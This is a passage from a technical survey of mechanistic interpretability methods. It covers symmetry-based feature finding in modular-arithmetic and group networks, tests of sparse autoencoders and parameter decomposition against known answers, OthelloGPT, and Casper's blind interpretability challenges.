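to the score of answer c. Expanding the square gives the product 2u(a)v(b), which combines the inputs. Averaged over all inputs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to the sum, over all frequencies, of û × v̂ × ŵ. Suppose each list has a total squared strength of 1. A neuron that puts everything into one frequency gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its strength equally between two, each wave has strength 0.707, and the neuron gets 2 × 0.707³ = 0.707. Concentrating on one frequency is better, and this is why the best networks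 consist of single-frequency neurons.

The proof also shows that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, a solution with the largest margin uses every frequency. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, more than the 448 required for p = 113, but relied on five of the 56 frequencies. The theorem does not cover transformers or ReLU, so the two results are consistent, but the margin argument explains the choice of basis better than it explains the number of frequencies used. In experiments with p = 71, the strongest frequency accounted for almost all of a neuron's input weights when the network and the penalty matched the theory. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty, it accounted for around 90%.

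The same method works for permutations of up to five objects, where it assigns each neuron to a single irreducible representation. For any finite group, He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by following the training process. They also narrow down the choice inside a block by proving that, in their simplified network, training turns the matrix behind each of a neuron's lists into one built from two vectors, the form Wu and colleagues had found in permutation networks. The proof does not single out particular vectors, so it does not explain the five special ones.

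He and colleagues tested the result on a group of 21 elements whose irreducible representations have matrices of size 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Each of the 20 neurons they displayed had concentrated on one representation and its complex conjugate. The part of the 3 × 3 matrices that two vectors could not explain shrank towards zero.

Predicting which representations a network will contain is harder. In experiments by He and colleagues, neurons chose large representations more often, because random initial weights put more strength into larger blocks. Marchetti and colleagues study networks that start with almost no weight at all and combine k group elements at once. Such networks learn one representation at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest value of

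(strength in the input encoding)^(k+1) ÷ (c × matrix size)^((k−1)/2)

where c is 1 for representations that can be written with real numbers and 2 for the rest. With one-hot inputs, all the strengths are equal, so small matrices come first. For two inputs, a representation with 4 × 4 matrices has half the value of one with single numbers. For six inputs, it has 1/32. One theory concerns how many neurons choose a representation and the other concerns the order of learning from a different starting point, so both can be right. But a researcher who knows the group can predict the kind of building block with more confidence than the selection a particular network will make.

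All three theories assume that the network trains on every possible input. He and colleagues leave open what happens when part of the table is missing, which is when grokking occurs.

### Learning a symmetry from examples

These theories begin with a group or a complete table. Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022), in *Bispectral Neural Networks*, begin with examples and try to learn the group that relates them. Their architecture builds on a formula called the bispectrum. For a function on a clock whose Fourier coefficients are f̂(k), it is

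B(j, k) = f̂(j) × f̂(k) × (conjugate of f̂(j + k))

Shifting the function by one hour on the five-hour clock rotates the first factor by j × 72 degrees and the second by k × 72 degrees. The conjugate rotates the opposite way, by (j + k) × 72 degrees, so the rotations cancel and B stays the same. The strengths of the separate waves also stay the same under a shift, but they leave out how the waves line up. The bispectrum preserves everything about the function except how far it has been shifted.

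The network uses a learned matrix in place of the Fourier transform. Training adjusts the matrix until transformed versions of the same original give the same output. The designers specify the form of the bispectrum and assume that the transformations commute. Given these constraints and the training examples, the network learns the group, its irreducible representations and a description of each example that the transformations don't change.

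One can check the result by reconstructing the group's multiplication table from the learned weights. This is a strict test because a wrong entry is easy to spot. In a commutative group, each element has a column of values, one for each wave, and multiplying the columns of two elements entry by entry gives the column of their combination. On the five-hour clock, the columns for 3 and 4 multiply to give the column for 2. *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) proves that insensitivity to a finite group can force a network's weights to become the group's Fourier transform. It also gives a formula for recovering the table from the weights, with error bounds for networks that are only approximately insensitive. The paper credits Sanborn and colleagues with the first experimental support.

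But a bispectral network is a separate model built to expose a symmetry. It could suggest a basis to try on another network trained on the same data, though we would still have to check whether that network uses it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) instead trained ordinary networks to predict group operations. They tested whether the networks' representations captured the identity element, commutativity and subgroups, all concepts that group theorists had already named, and found evidence that models can learn such properties.

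### Completing an operation table

A group's structure may also be recoverable from part of its operation table, because the operation must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). This is a strong restriction. Of the 161,280 ways to fill a 5 × 5 table so that no symbol repeats in a row or column, only 17,280 are relabelled versions of addition modulo 5, the only group with five elements. Standard methods for filling in tables do not work for groups because they look for rows that are mixtures of a few other rows. Each row of a group's table contains every symbol exactly once, and with one-hot entries the table has no redundancy of that kind.

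Huh (2026), in *Open Problem*, describes a method, known as HyperCube, that encourages associativity without checking the rule case by case. For a table with n symbols, it learns three n × n matrices for each symbol: A for when the symbol is the first input, B for when it is the second and C for when it is the answer. The model's value for "a combined with b gives c" is

T = (trace of A(a) × B(b) × C(c)) ÷ n

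which should be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Training fits the known entries while penalising solutions whose error would rise steeply if the matrices changed slightly.

This penalty is at least 3n² on a complete table. Huh reports a proof that it reaches this minimum only if the table is a group's multiplication table, up to relabelling, and that the matrices then form a representation of the group. On the five-hour clock, the minimum is 75. One part of the penalty favours associativity, and the other pushes the matrices towards full rank, whereas standard methods favour low rank. The result does not determine the axes, so finding the individual waves would still require diagonalising the learned matrices jointly.

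The user has to supply the known entries and assume that the task combines two items from a finite set, but does not have to name the group. Huh says that in earlier experiments the method completed tables exactly from few entries. *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that operations with a lower minimum penalty are easier to generalise from partial tables. Nobody has proved how many entries are enough, and Huh asks whether a number proportional to n log n would do. For the permutations of five objects, n log n is about 575 of the 14,400 entries, or 4%, whereas Chughtai and colleagues trained their networks on 40%.

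The preference for groups helps only when the task is close to a group operation. A method that searches for associativity has no particular advantage on an operation that lacks it. Power and colleagues found that networks learned modular addition more easily than some modular polynomials.

### Rotations and reflections in a vision model

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) takes the symmetry as given and examines how InceptionV1, a trained image classifier, represents it. Previous researchers had studied the network's early layers by hand and found families of neurons that detect the same pattern, such as a curve, at different angles. As the image rotates, one curve detector becomes less active and the next becomes more active.

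A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses the activations at one point in an image to predict the activations at the corresponding point in every transformed version of the image. Gorton used a group of 32 transformations (16 rotations and their mirror images), so each dictionary entry has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rotating or reflecting the image corresponds to rearranging the blocks, so one can compare two features by trying all 32 rearrangements and keeping the highest cosine similarity. Two detectors for the same curve at different angles then count as similar, although an ordinary autoencoder would list them as separate directions.

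Gorton used these similarities to map the features. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families people had proposed earlier and were easier to tell apart than those on a similar map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Inside a cluster for corners and dents, the features ranged from angular to curved. Comparing the blocks of a single feature also showed what kind of symmetry it had. A curve detector's blocks matched again only after a full turn, and a line detector's after half a turn, as expected from their shapes.

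The method finds which features belong together and how each responds to the transformations, but not the transformations themselves. Gorton compared the clusters by eye with families that were already known, and gives no score for how well they match. The result is therefore more a check on the method than a discovery about the network. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also objects that the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of transformations and that the crosscoder takes only images in their original orientation as input.

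### When a symmetry is hard to find or of little use

Rotations are an obvious transformation to try for images. Without an obvious candidate, one would have to search a huge set of transformations. There are about 10¹⁸⁴ ways to rearrange 113 symbols, and only 113 of them are shifts. Wang and colleagues avoid this search because each row of the addition table already contains a shift. This works for a task with 12,769 possible inputs, but no one can write out such a table for photographs or sentences.

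Missing and wrong entries are less of an obstacle if there are not too many. Wang and colleagues trained their main networks on 80% of the table, with random answers for some of those entries, and proved that on average this only scales down the useful part of the updates. The random error around that average grows as clean examples become scarce. The matrices used to calculate the basis from such a table would no longer commute exactly. A shift by one hour on a 113-hour clock rotates neighbouring frequencies by angles that differ by only about 3 degrees, so errors can mix them. Using several shifts together helps, because two frequencies that are close under one shift can be far apart under another.

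A symmetry can also hold for some inputs and fail for others. A slightly tilted 6 is still a 6, but after half a turn it is a 9. *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) presents a method that learns a separate range of angles for each kind of input. The method assumes that the transformations are rotations and that all angles within the range are equally common.

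Even an exact symmetry may reveal little about how to solve a task. For an experiment on mislabelled data, Wang and colleagues constructed an operation on 113 numbers. As in addition modulo 113, every answer appears exactly once in each row and column of the operation's table. Adding the same number to both inputs also increases the answer by that number, so the operation has a shift symmetry, and the eigenvectors of the shift are again the Fourier waves. But unlike in modular addition, adding 1 to only one input does not simply add 1 to the answer. They report that their network generally could not fit this operation accurately.

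## Tests of unsupervised methods on networks with known answers

Researchers who apply an unsupervised method to an unfamiliar network have no known answer to check the result against, and the usual scores are a poor substitute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts, such as the feature directions, at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automatic test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a known-answer test, researchers avoid this problem by running the method on data or a network whose features or mechanism they already know.

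### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

Recall that a sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector a into a long list, f = ReLU(Ea + c), and rebuilds it as â = Df + d. In the standard design, training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_L)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the total strength of the active entries, weighted by λ. The columns of D, which are the candidate feature directions, usually have length 1. Without this constraint, training could shrink the second term without changing the rebuilt vector, by making the entries smaller and the columns longer.

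The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is active, even if every direction is right. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1 and the autoencoder assigns it strength f. The loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the assigned strength is 0.9.

Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active entries. TopK keeps the k largest entries on each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch. Matryoshka autoencoders must rebuild the activations from a short first part of the list, then from progressively longer parts, which encourages common, general features to appear first.

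### Merging and absorption

Shrinkage doesn't change the directions, but the penalty that causes it can also favour the wrong ones. If two features always occur together, each with strength 1, and their directions are at right angles, the correct dictionary needs two active entries with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with one merged direction, halfway between them, needs a single entry of strength 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, so the merged dictionary has the lower loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without additional assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

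Absorption affects features that are nested. Suppose a network has a direction for "animal" and another, at right angles to it, for "dog". Every dog is an animal, so on dogs both features are active. An autoencoder with two entries could learn the two true directions. It could also keep the animal direction and replace the dog direction with the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1:

| Input | Total strength, true directions | Total strength, absorbing dictionary |
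|---|---|---|
| An animal other than a dog | 1 | 1 |
| A dog | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the absorbing one uses fewer active entries. But its animal entry is active on every animal except dogs, because the dog entry also represents "animal". Someone who reads the inputs that activate the animal entry will see only animals, label it "animal" and have no reason to suspect an exception.

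If the autoencoder has room for only one entry, it will learn a mixture of the animal and dog directions, an effect researchers call hedging. When half the animals are dogs, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is about 32 degrees from the animal direction, towards the dog direction.

These calculations show which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features to map where correct recovery gives way to merging. None recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged features. They all reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but used directions that didn't correspond to any particular feature. The typical cosine similarity to the nearest true feature was between 0.5 and 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery,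 and about ten times too many entries were active. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so merging may still occur in the others.

### Planted features on a larger scale

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a single direction, and each activation vector is the sum of the active features, about 34 at a time, plus a constant offset. Sparse autoencoders assume exactly this structure. The data also imitate some awkward properties of language. A few features are common and most are rare, and some tend to occur together. Of the features, 10,880 are arranged in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is.

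Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoders 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of features, because they think autoencoders for language models also have fewer entries than features. They treated each entry as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction and calculated its F1 score. The F1 score combines precision (how often the feature is present when the entry is active) with recall (how often the entry is active when the feature is present), and is 1 only if both are perfect.

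The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to read a feature from the activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information about these features that a supervised method could extract. The gap understates what the autoencoders missed, because 4,096 entries cannot give all 16,384 features a detector each.

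Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to feature quality. Matryoshka autoencoders found the best features but reconstructed the activations fairly poorly. A design called matching pursuit, which picks its active entries one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved and its features got worse, because it used accidental overlaps between directions.

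Korznikov and colleagues found a wider gap in a harder setting, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth design, recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

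Every feature here was a single direction by construction, so the sparse autoencoders' failures cannot be explained by features that are not single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and their training are at fault. Features that are not single directions may also contribute to the failures of sparse autoencoders on language models.

### Othello: an answer in the wrong terms

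Planted features are artificial, so researchers have also looked for networks that learn on their own something that can be checked. The most popular is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it and another of the player's discs enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network's input is only a list of moves, but researchers can work out the state of the board from those moves and check whether the network represents it.

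In the original OthelloGPT study, linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty did badly, while nonlinear probes did well. This suggested that the network represented the board in a nonlinear code.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then changed the question. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these worked very well. The reason is a piece of arithmetic. Let m be 1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then

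m × t

which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations. If the network has one direction for m and another for t, the probe can read either of them but not their product, which is the XOR function in another form. A nonlinear probe can multiply, so it had been converting a simple code into the researchers' terms.

The network's division of discs into mine and yours suits the task better, because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. One researcher expressed a single neuron's input weights in terms of the probes' directions and found that the neuron responds when square F2 is empty, F3 is yours and F4 is mine. That makes F2 a legal move, and the neuron's output favours F2. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) confirmed that the directions affect the network's predictions. Changing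 the activations along them made the network predict legal moves for the edited board, with almost no errors.

This history shows that a known-answer test can mislead even when researchers know the true state of the system, because their answer key may describe that state in different terms from the network's. Black moves about as often as white, so an autoencoder entry that perfectly detected "my disc on F3" would score about as well as guessing if checked against a list of black discs on the board.

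Once the linear code was known, OthelloGPT became a natural test for sparse autoencoders. A 2024 report on an online forum listed 180 facts to find, one for each of the three possible states of the 60 squares that start empty. An autoencoder entry passed for a fact if its AUROC was above 0.9. This means that when a random position where the fact is true is paired with a random one where it is false, the entry is more active on the true one in over 90% of pairs. Only 9 of the 180 facts had such an entry.

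One reader doubted the quality of the trained model and questioned whether the states of single squares were its natural features. Another pointed out that a sparsity penalty favours two entries, one for "A and B" and one for "A but not B", over a single entry for A, so the board might be recoverable from combinations of entries. The author replied that the result was only a single demonstration. Training on a layer nearer the middle of the network later raised the count to as many as 30, still a small minority.

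A larger study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, covered chess as well as Othello and responded to the second objection. According to the paper, earlier work had looked for single entries with both high precision and high recall, and had found them for only 33 of 192 square states. The new test measures how much of the board one can reconstruct from all the entries together. An entry helps if a fact is nearly always true when the entry is active, even if the entry misses many cases. For example, an entry that is active only when a knight is on f3 during the opening still identifies that knight.

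By this fairer standard, the autoencoders recovered much more, though linear probes still did better. Karvonen and colleagues also improved the results with a training method that starts with the usual penalty on the total strength of the entries and gradually shifts towards penalizing the number of active entries. But the test uses a list of facts about the board to decide what each entry means, so it measures whether someone who already knows about boards could read one from the entries, not whether someone who had never heard of Othello would discover that there was a board.

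More recent results are mixed. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with linear probes on OthelloGPT and favours the autoencoders, on the grounds that linear probes mainly pick up whatever is useful for classification. In another analysis, small decision trees built from handwritten statements about the game predicted 35.8% of the autoencoder features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 6.8% in the sixth. The later features may be messier, or they may represent things the handwritten statements don't cover.

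### A basis from what the next layer uses

Sparse autoencoders look at activations and ignore what the network does with them. The Local Interaction Basis, or LIB, uses both. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so that the right directions form an ordinary basis. They start at the network's output and work backwards. In each layer, the method takes four steps:

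1. Run principal component analysis and drop directions in which the activations hardly vary.
2. Rescale the remaining directions so that they all have the same variance.
3. Measure how much a small change in each direction would alter the features of the next layer, on every input.
4. Rotate the axes to line up with the directions of strongest influence, and drop any that have none.

The second step deliberately makes the points vary equally in every direction, which is the kind of tie that made PCA fail on the five-hour clock. The choice of axes then depends entirely on what the next layer uses.

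On five transformers trained to add modulo 113, LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that vary but have no effect. In the middle layer examined, the five networks' PCA bases had about 14 such directions in total, and their LIB bases had three. LIB also needed fewer connections across the attention layer to keep accuracy above 99.9%, though across the MLP layer it needed fewer in only three of the five networks.

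LIB and PCA did about equally well on the main test here, which was finding the separate waves. The researchers took the ten most important directions in each of three layers and counted how many had more than 90% of their variance explained by a single frequency. The methods tied in three of the five networks, PCA led by 16 to 14 in a fourth, and LIB led by 13 to 5 in the last. LIB may have done no better because two frequencies can have equal influence on the next layer, just as they can have equal variance, and the fourth step then has no way to choose between them and their mixtures. The paper shows a network in which LIB separates the frequencies neatly into modules, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked it as the simplest of the five.

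LIB did better on a small image classifier, where it found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. PCA had spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along LIB's direction to its average for the correct category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which showed that the network was using it. On GPT-2 small, an early language model, the first four directions tracked a word's position in the text, but most of the others they looked at made little sense. Overall, LIB's directions were no easier to interpret than principal components.

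*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) tests another method directly on modular addition. The method starts from a table of how strongly a training step on one example would change the network's output on another, and takes the table's main eigenvectors as candidate features. In a plain MLP, the space spanned by a group of these eigenvectors lined up with the space spanned by the Fourier waves. The test compared only the spaces, so a researcher who didn't already know the waves would still have to find the right axes within the eigenvectors' space.

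### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. The idea is that a network uses only part of its machinery on any one input, so the machinery should come apart into pieces that one can remove whenever they are not in use. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component is a full set of weights for the network, and training adjusts the components to meet three goals:

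- Added together, the components equal the original weights.
- On each input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output. APD estimates from gradients how much each component contributes, keeps the top k, runs the network with only those, and penalises any difference in the output.
- Each active component is simple, which means that its matrices read from and write to as few independent directions as possible, in as few layers as possible.

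The first test used the toy model of superposition, which stores five features in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Each column of its weight matrix W serves one feature, so the expected answer is five components with one column each. Standard matrix methods cannot find these components because a matrix with two rows splits into at most two independent parts. APD found all five, and their columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones. However, they were only 89% as long, similar to the shrinkage seen in sparse autoencoders.

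A second toy model computes x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD again found a component for each function, both in this model and in a version with the neurons spread over two layers. Some components also computed part of another function, more often in the two-layer version.

APD was expensive, because every component is as large as the network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method (SPD) that works as follows:

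1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many small pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction.
2. For each input, let a small learned function give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, and a piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent.
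4. Penalise any change in the network's output, and also penalise high importances.

The random numbers make the test strict because the network has to work with any mixture of the unimportant pieces partly removed, not just with all of them gone. A piece can therefore have a low importance only if the network can work without it on that input.

SPD recovered the five pentagon directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and almost no shrinkage. A further test used the same model with an extra matrix that copies its two hidden numbers unchanged. A method that rewards only sparse activity can keep splitting such a matrix into ever finer features. SPD split it into two pieces, the fewest possible, and still found the original five directions, while APD failed on this model.

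On the model with 100 functions, APD and SPD disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the rest of the network. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that are nearly always active together. The SPD paper interprets these as one large component and suggests that APD got the wrong answer because k was badly chosen. It also acknowledges initial uncertainty about the right answer, even though the network's mechanism was supposed to be known. The 50 pieces do not line up with any particular axes, since any 50 that add up to the same matrix will do. Symmetry leaves the same freedom inside a block of a permutation network.

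Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to attention layers and tested it on a two-layer transformer that has to find an earlier copy of a marker and repeat the symbol after it. This requires two steps. In the first layer, the symbol after the earlier marker attends to the position before it and records what is there. In the second, the final marker attends to that symbol and copies it. SPD recovered this circuit, using one piece for each of five matrices and 11 for the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 symbols. The decomposed model's first-layer attention pattern still differed noticeably from the original's. Christensen and Smith warn that the true mechanism of even a toy transformer is difficult to establish, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations.

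*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD still removes random amounts of the unimportant pieces, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains against it. This helps catch pieces that cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 3. Random removals can miss such combinations when they are rare.

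They also added a penalty on pieces that are active too often, because two unrelated mechanisms can share a piece. If both write to the same direction and are never active on the same input, their sum is still a single piece, and splitting it would not reduce the number of active pieces on any input. The new penalty for a piece active on n inputs is n log₂(1 + n). This is about 1,530 for one shared piece active on 200 inputs, but about 1,332 in total for two separate pieces active on 100 each, so splitting the shared piece now lowers the penalty.

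Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a small language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, roughly 205 of them for each word fragment. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of this model, so they relied on indirect checks. After 20 steps of the search for damaging removals, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. After 160 steps, the difference was 25.3. They argue that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable, but it is unclear from these results how much of the decomposition reflects the model's own mechanisms.

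### The missing test on modular addition

Researchers seem to have published few, if any, tests of sparse autoencoders or parameter decomposition on networks that do modular addition or combine permutations. This is surprising, because these are the networks they understand best.

Such a test is likely to be difficult, because parameter decomposition is designed to find pieces that are unnecessary on most inputs, and the network that adds modulo 113 uses all five of its frequencies on every input. The method would probably split the embedding into one piece for each of the 113 numbers, because a sum then needs only two pieces, whereas a split into cosines and sines needs all ten every time. The result would be an accurate lookup table with no cosines or sines in it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the pentagon of the five-hour clock similarly tends to learn one direction per number.

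The forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. In the discussion, however, one participant was unsure whether VPD could in practice separate two circuits that are sometimes active at the same time. Modular addition would be a demanding test of this, and anyone could check the answer.

### How the answer gets in

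Even when a method has passed a known-answer test, its users had help that nobody would have with an unfamiliar network. Korznikov and colleagues gave their autoencoders the true values, 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time. Three designs failed even with these settings, which makes their failure more convincing. TopK achieved 99.9%, but that result is less convincing because someone who didn't know the true values would have had to guess both.

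APD needs a similar number, k, the expected number of active components. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers would not usually know k in advance, and their correction of APD's earlier result shows that a poor choice can produce a neat but wrong decomposition. For the pentagon, Braun and colleagues also had to change how they estimated each component's contribution, which did not help in their other experiments. They could tell the change was needed because they knew what the five components should look like.

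SPD does not need k, but it needs a weight for the penalty on importances. When this weight was too high, SPD also split the disputed output matrix into roughly one piece per function, the answer its authors reject. A user who didn't know the right answer would have had some warning, because the errors in the network's output also increased. When the weight was too low, a single function activated many pieces, which is harder to recognise as a mistake without knowing how many there should be.

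The pieces also have to be sorted into complete mechanisms. In the SPD experiments, the researchers did this by eye, since they knew the correct groups. A test shared by Goodfire, the company where VPD's main developers work, grouped the pieces from 20 decomposed toy models by how often they were active together. The groups scored 0.99 for agreement with the known mechanisms, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but the test supplied the correct number of groups in advance.

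When the true features are unknown, users have to choose settings and designs by what they can measure, usually reconstruction and sparsity. In the test with 16,384 planted features, a user choosing by reconstruction would have picked matching pursuit over Matryoshka, even though Matryoshka found better features.

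## Blind challenges: explaining a network when the answer is withheld or unknown

In a blind challenge, the people explaining a network don't know the answer, so they can't adjust a method until its output looks right, as people using known-answer tests can. Some challenges hide the network's task. In others, everyone knows the task, but nobody knows how the network performs it.

### Two secret labelling rules

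Researchers mostly explain networks they picked themselves. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper argues that they often pick networks that suit their methods, which makes it hard to know whether the methods would work on other networks. In February 2023, Casper therefore trained two small networks on secret rules and invited others to find the rules and the networks' mechanisms.

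The first network sorts images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, into two classes. Casper told participants that one sentence could describe the rule and that the network got 95.58% of test images right. They also received an image of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn studied a layer of 200 neurons near the output. They ran PCA on its activations, which formed a V along the first two components, with class 0 images at the corner and class 1 images along the two arms. They also generated images that strongly activate each neuron. The images for neurons associated with one arm showed shapes like a 1, and those for the other arm showed the same shape with light and dark reversed. The hint image was the furthest point along the first arm, and its negative lined up with the second arm.

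By trial and error they found a formula that separates the classes. If x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and c is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint image, the similarity is the sum over all pixels of

x × (c − ½)

Images with intermediate similarity are in class 0, and the rest are in class 1. This formula matched the network's classification on 96.2% of images.

Casper's rule used the distance |x − c|, added up over all pixels, and put middling distances in class 0. That is almost the same rule. Where c is 0 the distance is x, and where c is 1 it is 1 − x, so if the hint image has only black and white pixels,

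total distance = constant − 2 × similarity

They tested the mechanism with causal scrubbing, which swaps each neuron's activation for its activation on another image that the explanation treats as equivalent. When they made all the permitted swaps at once, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same.

This success needed no theory, because PCA and images of the neurons exposed the structure, and a 1 is easy to recognise. Casper regrets giving the hint because one person used it to find the rule by experimenting with the model, without examining its internals. But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had seen the 1s in the neuron images before they tried the hint, and Casper is confident that they would have succeeded without it.

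The second network is a one-layer transformer, based on Nanda's code for modular addition. It takes two numbers x and y from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Participants could see the correct label for every pair as a picture, next to the network's own labels. Casper withheld the formula:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
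5. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5.
6. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 30 and y = 40, the second and third steps give 3 − 2 = 1. Since 30^1.5 is about 164.3 and 164 leaves a remainder of 4, the fourth step subtracts 1, so z is 0 and the label is 1. For x = 30 and y = 10, the second step adds nothing, so z ends at −3 and the label is 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find this formula. They noticed that the network gave the same label for 92.9% of pairs when they fixed its attention weights at their averages. With fixed attention, the MLP layer receives a part that depends on x plus a part that depends on y. Only two directions mattered much, and the network outputs 1 roughly when

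A(x) + B(y) > s and C(x) + D(y) > t

where A, B, C and D are lists of learned numbers, and s and t are thresholds. These four lists reproduce 91.5% of the network's labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture in a compressed form and filled in the missing pairs from their neighbours. In that case nobody could read the formula from the weights, because the network never learned it. When they scrubbed everything their account treated as irrelevant, accuracy was 94.1%, against 98.6% for the intact network.

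Each challenge took the two of them about 24 working hours, and the tests took a few more days. Several others told Casper they were stuck.

Casper declared the second challenge solved "with an asterisk", since the task had been to recover the formula. Casper also argued that if networks often interpolate instead of learning a program, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms like the one for modular addition, and even an excellent explanation of a network may teach them nothing about the problem it was trained on. One network is weak evidence of how often this happens, especially one trained on a deliberately awkward formula. But the case shows that an explanation of a network can be correct without containing the rule behind its training data, which is a serious limit for scientists who hope to learn that rule from the network.

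### A second explanation of the same transformer

After Casper published the formula, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* gave a different account of the transformer. It treats the picture of labels as 113 rows, one for each x. Every row has one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, or one or two switches between the labels, starting from either. According to this account, some neurons push the output toward 1 on the right of a row, some toward 1 along the whole row, some toward 0 on the left, and some toward 0 on the right. Four of the 1,024 neurons, one of each kind, match the network's output on 98.7% of pairs on their own.

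The same write-up reports a gap in the first explanation. Holding six of the eight attention heads constant and leaving the other two alone raised agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 98.9%. Those two heads seem to pass on information about y, so attention did more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected.

This work took about a month and was not blind. Its author drew the formula's boundaries over the plots of the neurons to read them, and picked the four neurons deliberately. As a check, the author set a transformer's weights by hand according to the same idea and reproduced Casper's labels exactly, but conceded that a plausible algorithm could pass this check and still be wrong. The author also pointed out that if the new account is right and the old one wrong, causal scrubbing failed to detect the old one's error.

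The two accounts may be closer than that. With attention fixed, the input to every neuron is a function of x plus a function of y. A row-painting neuron needs exactly this form, because x sets the point where the colour changes and y determines which side of it the pair is on. Whether to call the result an algorithm remains in dispute. The author suggests that the network could have a coherent method for colouring rows and still interpolate to find where each colour changes.

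### A hash function hidden in a network

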